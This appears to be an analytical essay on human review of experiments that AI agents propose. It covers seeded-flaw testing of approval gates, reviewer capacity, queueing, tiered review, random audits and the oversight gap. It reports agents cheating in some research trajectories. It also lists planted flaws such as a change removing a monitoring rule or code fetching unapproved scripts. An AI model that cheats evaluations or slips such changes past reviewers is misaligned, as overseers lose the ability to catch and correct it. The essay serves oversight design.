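The gate could wrongly refuse safety research more often than other work, because experiments such as plan C, which trains a model to lie, look alarming even when they are well designed. The test set should therefore include sound plans that look dangerous and harmful plans that look dull. Someone should also reread a random sample of refusals, because refusing a good experiment leaves little evidence of the mistake, while approving a bad one may eventually cause visible trouble.

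### What a second reviewer adds

If either of two reviewers can stop a plan and each misses 10% of the harmful ones, the pair misses 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they miss the same plans. A seeded test can show where a real pair falls between these extremes, as long as both reviewers see every seeded plan and the organisation records who missed which. If each misses 30 of 300 seeded plans, independent errors would overlap on about three. If they overlap on 20, the pair misses almost 7%, and the second reviewer has added much less than you would expect from their separate scores.

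When a person reviews only the plans that a model has flagged, a harmful plan gets through if either of them misses it. If the model flags 90% of harmful plans and the person recognises 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The person can dismiss false alarms but can't catch harmful plans the model missed. To have a chance of catching those, people also need to read some of the plans that the model passed.

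### How many seeded tests are enough

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no misses in n tests falls to 5% when the miss rate p is about 3/n. After n tests without a miss, an organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below roughly 3/n. The table also shows how much one miss changes this limit.

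| Seeded plans tested | 95% upper limit with no misses | 95% upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

If the gate catches the flaw in all 300 tests, that supports a claim that its miss rate is below 1%, but only for the kinds of flaw tested. Three hundred versions of the same bug are closer to one test than to 300. If the set contains 50 examples of each of six kinds, catching them all shows only that the miss rate for each kind is below about 6%.

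The TSA's inspection office has run tests on this scale. GAO describes 280 attempts to get past checkpoints at larger airports with one category of threat, assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags. The office chooses airports at random, reports a confidence interval with each detection rate and decides before testing which results it will exclude. An AI company should copy the last rule in particular, because it is easy to decide after an embarrassing miss that the test was unfair.

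Testing people takes much longer than testing models. Reading 300 Tier 2 plans would take a signer between 225 and 450 hours. If a signer handles five plans a day and one in 20 is seeded, they will see about 60 seeded plans in a year, and catching all of them would support a miss rate below 5%. Pooling ten signers' results would give a much tighter limit on the group's miss rate, though it could hide one signer who misses many seeded plans.

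### Choosing realistic flaws

Professional judgement alone is a poor way to choose the flaws. GAO found that the TSA office responsible for local tests didn't use the agency's formal risk assessments. The 2016 assessment listed 20 attack scenarios involving the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, yet only one of the office's 30 test scenarios the following year used those lanes. The inspection office drew on current intelligence as well as risk assessments, and it generally avoided testing weaknesses it already understood.

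For an approval gate, the best source is the company's own record of incidents and near misses. Seeded plans could include:

- a training objective that rewards the wrong reply
- code that downloads an unapproved script once the run starts
- real customer records inside one of plan B's copied websites
- a "tidying" change that removes a monitoring rule
- several small runs that together exceed a compute limit

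The last example needs a series of plans spread over days, because a test of single plans can't show whether anyone notices the total.

Each planted flaw should change as little of a real plan as possible, and one team should prepare them all. About 80 local TSA teams built their own test items, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some were easier to detect than others. A refusal should count as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted flaw. Otherwise, a reviewer could get credit for rejecting a backdoored plan over a missing reference.

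Replacing flaws that are easy to catch keeps the test useful, but removing hard ones because people miss them would raise the score without improving the gate. A fixed subset of flaws, kept secret and used sparingly, would let the company compare scores from year to year.

### When to repeat the tests and who sees the results

A company should run the full set of test plans before changing the reviewer model or its instructions, and again when a new agent starts submitting plans. Laboratories usually receive test samples three times a year, according to the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, but that is too infrequent for reviewer models, which a company can replace overnight. Human reviewers need a small, regular supply of seeded plans and an occasional announced test of their knowledge.

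If a kind of error keeps turning up after approval and isn't in the seeded set, testers should add it. One way to find such errors is to sample research outputs and record what defects they had, how serious each was and whether someone found it during review or later, as Chan and colleagues suggest. They consider this harder than most of their other measures, partly because researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis.

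Signers should see their own results soon after each test, while they still remember the plan. The details of flaws that got past the gate should go only to the people fixing them and to auditors. Agents should not be able to read these details, so the files must stay out of shared code and training data.

The TSA keeps its detection rates for airport security secret, while the law on laboratory results, as FindLaw reproduces it, calls for making them available "upon request of any person". Chan and colleagues note that overall detection rates are less sensitive than breakdowns that reveal particular methods of attack. An AI company could reasonably publish the number of tests in each tier, the misses, the wrong refusals and the confidence limits. An outside auditor should see the full records and be free to plant flaws without warning, since a company that writes all its own tests can make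 them easy.

Someone also has to fix the flaws that the tests find. Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to the agency's central process for resolving them, and GAO found that the process had formally resolved none. Assigning an office to start the work took up to seven months. GAO reports that the TSA's parent department later added deadlines for steps such as naming an owner. A company should assign each flaw the gate misses to a named person within a day or two, and send plans with the same kind of risk to a higher tier until the gate passes a new test.

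## Whether human scrutiny of each experiment can keep up with automated research

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues take the first number from Favaro and Wright's September 2026 report and the second from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, and people read about one in every one to two million. OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its coding agents implies that a larger share of trajectories, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, went to further review.

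These figures describe the monitoring of agent activity. Neither company seems to have published how many experiment plans people read, and the monitoring rates can't be applied to plans, because a transcript might record a five-minute bug fix while one plan might lead to dozens of transcripts. But the figures show that people can't read everything agents write. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem alone produced 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Plans are much shorter, so people could conceivably read all of them.

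### What it would take to read every plan

In the August 2026 study of automated alignment research, agents wrote a short paper about each of the 1,601 methods they proposed. Chen and colleagues say that people could not have inspected so many methods by rerunning them, and they required the papers partly so that a person could at least understand what each agent had tried. Even a light check of 20 minutes per paper would take about 534 hours, or 15 weeks for one reviewer working 35 hours a week. At 45 to 90 minutes per paper, the planning guess for a Tier 2 sign-off, it would take 34 to 69 weeks. If models handled most of the papers and sent 2% to a person, that person could read the 32 papers in about 11 hours at 20 minutes each.

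Human researchers in the study were paid $150 an hour, so a 20-minute review would cost $50. The computing needed to run an agent's model costs about $4 an hour, so one review costs about as much as 12.5 hours of an agent's work. But reviewing all 1,601 papers would cost only about $80,000, a small sum for a company that runs thousands of agents. It is harder to find enough people who understand the research well enough to refuse some of it.

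If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform proposed one experiment a day and each review took 20 minutes, the company would need more than 1,400 full-time reviewers. Many of those agents do engineering work and might never propose an experiment, but one proposal a day is slow for an agent that does research. If the ten teams of five agents in the August study used their full 48 hours, each agent produced a new method about every hour and a half.

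### How a queue builds up

A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each plan can finish 105 a week. If agents submit 120, the backlog grows by 15 a week:

backlog = (plans arriving per week − plans reviewed per week) × number of weeks

After a year, 780 plans are waiting for review, and a new one waits more than seven weeks. Overtime can shorten the queue for a while, but the queue will grow without limit as long as plans arrive faster than people review them.

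Even when the reviewer can keep up on average, waits can be long, because plans arrive in bunches. In a standard textbook model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

If each review takes 20 minutes, the wait is 80 minutes when the reviewer spends 80% of their working time on reviews, more than six hours at 95%, and 33 working hours at 99%. A gate therefore needs reviewers with time to spare, which may be hard to defend when a company sets its budget.

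A backlog may never appear, because busy reviewers can read faster. Cutting each review from 20 minutes to 15 would let the same person finish 140 plans a week, which would clear the queue but hide the fact that reviews had become less careful. Pistillo and colleagues warn that overwhelmed reviewers will either rubber-stamp agents' work or hand the reviewing to more agents. Organisations should therefore track review times as well as queue length.

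Another option is to cap the number of plans each project can have waiting for review. The agents would then have to choose which ideas to submit, and Kanke's experiment gave no reason to trust their rankings. Someone on the project would therefore need to choose instead, which also takes time, though less than a full review.

People could have reviewed every plan in the August study. Each agent produced about 32 methods, one after another. If all 50 agents ran at once and needed a person's approval before each method, 20-minute reviews and a seven-hour working day would limit each agent to about four methods a day. The work would take eight working days instead of two days and nights. About ten full-time reviewers could handle it if they spread the work evenly. This much review would be reasonable for dangerous experiments, but it is a lot for half-hour training runs on small models.

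### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl explained why speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share s of the original time stays the same and the rest goes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a ten-hour research cycle includes one hour of human review and agents do everything else 20 times faster, the other nine hours shrink to 27 minutes. The whole cycle then takes an hour and 27 minutes, which makes it about 6.9 times faster. Even if the agents' part took no time, the hour of review would limit the speedup to ten times.

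Making the agents another five times faster would raise the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 9.2, while halving the amount of human review would raise it to 10.5 without improving the agents. This creates pressure to cut review. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The example also assumes that a reviewer is free as soon as the plan arrives. If the plan waits eight hours first, the accelerated cycle takes almost nine and a half hours, so the company gains very little from its faster agents. Agents can work on something else in the meantime, which protects the organisation's total output better than any single project. But they will eventually run out of approved work if reviewers can't keep up.

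Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people, so without the waits they could finish in as little as a fifth of the time. Someone who runs several sessions at once will leave most of them waiting at any given moment, so the finding does not show that people are using agents inefficiently.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives other figures from the same Anthropic study. By August 2026, agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems accounted for 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. The published figures don't show how much of this work was careful checking rather than writing instructions.

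### Four ways to stretch human attention

Risk tiers spare people from reviewing most experiments, but they help less as the number of proposals grows. If agents proposed 30,000 experiments a day and 2% needed human review, people would have to review 600 plans a day. At 45 minutes each, that would be full-time work for 64 people. A company with only ten reviewers could handle about 93 plans a day, or 0.3% of all proposals, and that share would halve each time the number of proposals doubled. Managers would then be tempted to loosen the tiers until the existing staff could handle the workload. Instead, the company should use the tiers to determine how many reviewers it needs, and if it can't find enough, it should run fewer of the experiments that need review.

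Models can screen far more material than human reviewers can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search whose first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Reading those at 20 minutes each would have kept about 1,700 people busy for a year, so Anthropic used its own models to investigate them. Even so, the search did not uncover a January incident until August. Detection that late would be useless at an approval gate, where the filter has to detect the problem before the experiment starts.

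How a filter ranks its flags also matters a great deal. If 100 of Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags were serious and people picked 50 to read at random, they would find a serious one about once every 20 weeks. In practice, automated filtering and summaries help select the 50, so if the models rank the cases badly, people can read each case very carefully and still miss most of the serious ones. The seeded tests described earlier should include serious flaws that a filter is likely to rank low.

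A person can also approve a whole family of similar runs. For the work on sycophancy in the August study, an approval might set these limits:

- The agents may train only one named model with 2 billion parameters.
- Each run uses one GPU for at most 30 minutes, and the family includes no more than 250 runs.
- The training data comes from listed public datasets or from the model itself.
- The training program has no network access.
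- The launcher deletes each trained model after scoring unless a person decides to keep it.
- The approval expires after three days.

The launcher can enforce most of these limits, and reviewer models would still read the code for each run. One such approval for each of the ten alignment failures, at 90 minutes each, would take a person 15 hours, compared with 534 hours for reading every paper. Grouping the runs makes sense because the agents' ideas were often alike. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers.

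The experiments within an approved family can change over time, though. For two of the ten failures, the agents switched from imitating example answers to preference optimization when it worked better, and for all ten, their methods became more complex. A limit on compute would not have caught either change. Chen and colleagues had a model build a list of common types of method from the research literature and then classified each proposal. A gate could use a similar list and hold the first run of any type that the original approval did not cover until a person reviews it. Reviewers could then skip further versions of familiar methods.

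Reviewers could save time by giving an agent with a good record wider limits for the same kind of work. But a good record on half-hour runs is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on week-long ones. Larger models, new data sources and wider network access should still need fresh approval.

Random audits are the cheapest way to check whether the other three methods are working. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 trajectories. If people had audited 80 trajectories at random and recognised every case of cheating, they would have had about an 86% chance of finding at least one:

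1 − (1 − 80/1,601)³⁹ ≈ 0.86

But on average the auditors would have found only about two of the 39. If they recognised only half of the cases they saw, the chance of finding any would fall to about 63%. And if they found two in 80, the overall rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to almost 9%.

An audit is therefore useful for discovering that a problem exists, but much less useful for removing it. When an audit finds a serious case, someone should search the remaining runs for the same problem. Some audits should also happen before the run. The launcher could hold a small random sample of Tier 0 and Tier 1 plans until a person has read them, which would show what the reviewer models were letting through while there was still time to stop it.

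For the August study, ten family approvals, full readings of 2% of the papers and an audit of 80 trajectories would take about 52 hours, assuming 20 minutes per reading or audit. That is a tenth of the time needed to read every paper, though long trajectories could take more than 20 minutes to audit. One person could realistically do this work in a week and a half, but most methods would still run without anyone having read them.

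### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs, which they call oversight demand, and the oversight it gets. They also distinguish the oversight people carry out from oversight capacity, which includes staff time, expertise and monitoring tools. A company can have plenty of capacity and still skip reviews to save time or money.

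The gap between the review a laboratory needs and the review it does can widen even while oversight improves. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 hours of review a month and does 800. A year later it needs 3,000 and does 2,000. Its reviewers are doing two and a half times as much work, but the gap has grown from 200 hours to 1,000.

Automation could widen or narrow the gap between the scrutiny experiments need and the scrutiny they get. Researchers freed from routine coding could have more time to review. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better agents might also make fewer mistakes. But agents also produce more work to check, and their results may become harder for people to follow. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they gained from running experiments themselves.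 Chan and colleagues add that if AI progress speeds up, each decision could matter more, because the next model might be a much bigger advance on the last one.

Researchers may use the time that automation saves them to make AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. A company that wants automation to help human review catch up with research should therefore reserve some of that time for review. If automation saves a team 100 hours a week, for example, the company could set aside 20 of them for reading plans and repeating analyses. Otherwise the time will probably go to the work with the nearest deadline.

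### Letting human review set the pace

If a company's agents propose experiments faster than its reviewers can check them, it could run only as many as the reviewers can handle. The best argument for this is that every shortcut depends on someone having guessed where the danger will be. A person who reads every plan might notice something that no tier or filter covers. Slower research would also give outside institutions more time to respond to its results.

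Human review already sets the pace of some AI training at Anthropic. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models learn by trial and error, for several weeks on unreleased models. It built a classifier to monitor them, and most of the training has resumed, but some high-risk environments remain paused until people can review them manually. The company accepted delays to its most worrying work, while software quickly took over monitoring the rest.

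Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that frontier laboratories be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposal would not require anyone to approve individual experiments. But reviewers could use the wait to look for problems in the research behind the new model before that model helps build its successor. In that time, ten people could spend 20 minutes on each of 9,000 to 13,500 experiment plans.

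Slowing all automated research equally could be a serious mistake, because it would delay safety research too. If alignment research has to wait for people while capabilities research does not, an automated laboratory could, for example, make ten years' worth of progress on capabilities in one year but only two years' worth on making the resulting systems safe. An approval gate might widen this gap, because alignment experiments often involve deceptive or otherwise harmful models and so go to the slowest review tiers.

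A priority queue for safety research would help, but it would give teams a reason to describe ordinary projects as safety research. Some projects are also hard to classify, since a method for supervising a stronger model may make it easier to build one. People should therefore decide case by case which projects get priority. If reviewers still can't keep up, the company should delay capability experiments first.

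Competition also makes human review harder to maintain. Pistillo and colleagues argue that as automation spreads, companies give up more by keeping each remaining human step, especially if they expect an early lead to last. A company that slowed down alone might lose its position to a less careful rival. That risk is a good argument for common rules, such as the legislation Amodei wants, but a weaker argument for running dangerous experiments without human review, because the harm could arrive long before any competitive benefit.

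### Keeping people for the highest tiers

Another approach is to focus human review on experiments that could do serious or permanent damage. Most small training runs are easy to undo, and people who must approve hundreds of them will probably stop reading carefully. With fewer plans to read, reviewers could spend an hour or more on each, talk to the human sponsor and check the conditions before the run begins.

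Human review of each large experiment may remain practical even if the total number of experiments grows enormously, because large experiments tend to be slower and fewer. In another part of the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested just over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Reviewing 50 plans at 45 to 90 minutes each would take 38 to 75 hours, so a few people working in shifts could have read every plan without slowing the work much. A 90-minute review adds about 1% to the length of a five-day training run.

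Chen and colleagues expect some future alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days, so researchers may need many long runs to study them. They worry that this will make alignment progress slower than capability progress. But fewer, longer runs are easier for a review board to manage. People can't read everything because of the fast, cheap runs, which are also the easiest to undo.

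The weakness of tiered review is that somebody or something still has to pick out the dangerous experiments. The Hugging Face attack grew out of security tests that would each have looked ordinary, so a company that watched only its highest tier could miss the start of a similar problem. Reviewers who see only exceptional cases may also forget what normal work looks like. Each reviewer could read a few randomly chosen Tier 0 and Tier 1 plans every week, which would help with both problems and take perhaps an hour or two per person.

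More experiments will also fall into the highest tiers if agents become capable enough to run large experiments by themselves. A company should then add reviewers or limit the number of such experiments. Moving them into a lower tier because the board is busy would defeat the purpose of board review.

### Overseeing programmes and results

The remaining option is to review a whole line of research and the results people want to rely on, instead of approving each run. This makes problems such as the lucky reruns in the August study much easier to see, because reviewers can compare several runs of the same method.

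Programme reviews also let people focus on choices that affect many experiments. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, whereas methods developed with several benchmarks did well on a separate test. The choice of benchmarks therefore affected every method in a project, and reviewing it for an hour could easily be more useful than using that time to read three of the methods.

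Human suggestions about where to start did not seem to help the agents. The researchers gave each of 30 runs an idea from an experienced human researcher, and these runs scored about the same as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The test covered only performance on clearly measurable problems, so it doesn't show that people can safely stop choosing research directions. But it does suggest that people could leave many of the detailed ideas to agents and concentrate on what the project measures and how anyone will use the results.

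A good programme review would take place before the agents do something that makes later mistakes more damaging, such as training a larger model or building the next 100 experiments on one result. The reviewer should ask for a fresh analysis of the important data and look at the lines of research that the agents abandoned. Weekly meetings would be easier to organise, but agents could build a great deal on a bad result between meetings.

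This approach is too slow to prevent sudden or irreversible harm. It also works best when there is a clear way to test the result, which many questions in alignment research lack. On those questions, an early mistake can undermine all the later work, yet the final report may still be persuasive.

For most organisations, the best arrangement at present is probably for people to approve the highest-tier experiments individually and review the rest as programmes, with random audits of single runs. If people can't do those jobs properly, organisations should fall back on limiting the total number of experiments to what people can review. This judgement depends heavily on how well the models sort and review experiments, and there is still little published evidence on that.

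### What evidence would decide the question

An organisation could learn a lot by having people review a random sample of plans from every tier and record what the models missed. The table shows how several possible findings should affect the choice.

| Finding | Best response |
|---|---|
| People often find serious flaws in Tier 0 and Tier 1 plans that models approved | Let human review set the pace until the models improve |
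| Nearly all the serious flaws are in Tiers 2 and 3 | Keep people for those tiers |
| Most flaws appear only when someone compares runs or repeats an analysis | Put more time into reviewing programmes and results |
| People miss more flaws as their workload grows | Hire more reviewers or accept fewer plans |
| Safety projects wait longer than equally risky capability projects | Give chosen safety projects priority and slow the others |

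Chan and colleagues propose several measurements that companies could make. Among the easier ones to start with are how researchers divide their time, which permissions agents have, and how often AI systems contribute to high-stakes decisions. Counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process would take more work. Sampling finished research for defects, as described earlier, would take the most work, but it is probably the most valuable measurement for an approval gate because it could show whether a person would have caught a defect by reading the original plan.

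A direct comparison would be better still. A company could randomly assign low-risk experiments to either individual human review or programme review, then have independent investigators examine them all. If 2.4% normally had a serious problem and individual review cut that to 1.2%, the trial would need about 1,900 experiments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading the plans in one group for 20 minutes each would take about 640 hours, which is feasible for a large laboratory. Deliberately adding flaws to some experiments could reduce the number needed. No trial of this kind seems to have been published.

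The company should also measure how much time each type of research loses while waiting for approval. If a gate delays capability work by 5% and safety work by 30%, it may make the overall problem worse even if it catches some bad experiments. Outsiders would currently have trouble checking this. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was originally going to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through.

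Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat growing delays in resolving alerts as a warning that human reviewers are overloaded. They also want companies to report separately the alerts that AI agents resolve without a person. A company could apply both ideas to its approval gate. For example, it could decide in advance that if Tier 2 plans wait more than two working days, or if the typical review takes less than half its usual time, the launcher will stop accepting new Tier 2 plans from capability projects until the reviewers catch up. The limits would need testing, but setting them before a busy period would make it harder to quietly lower review standards during one.
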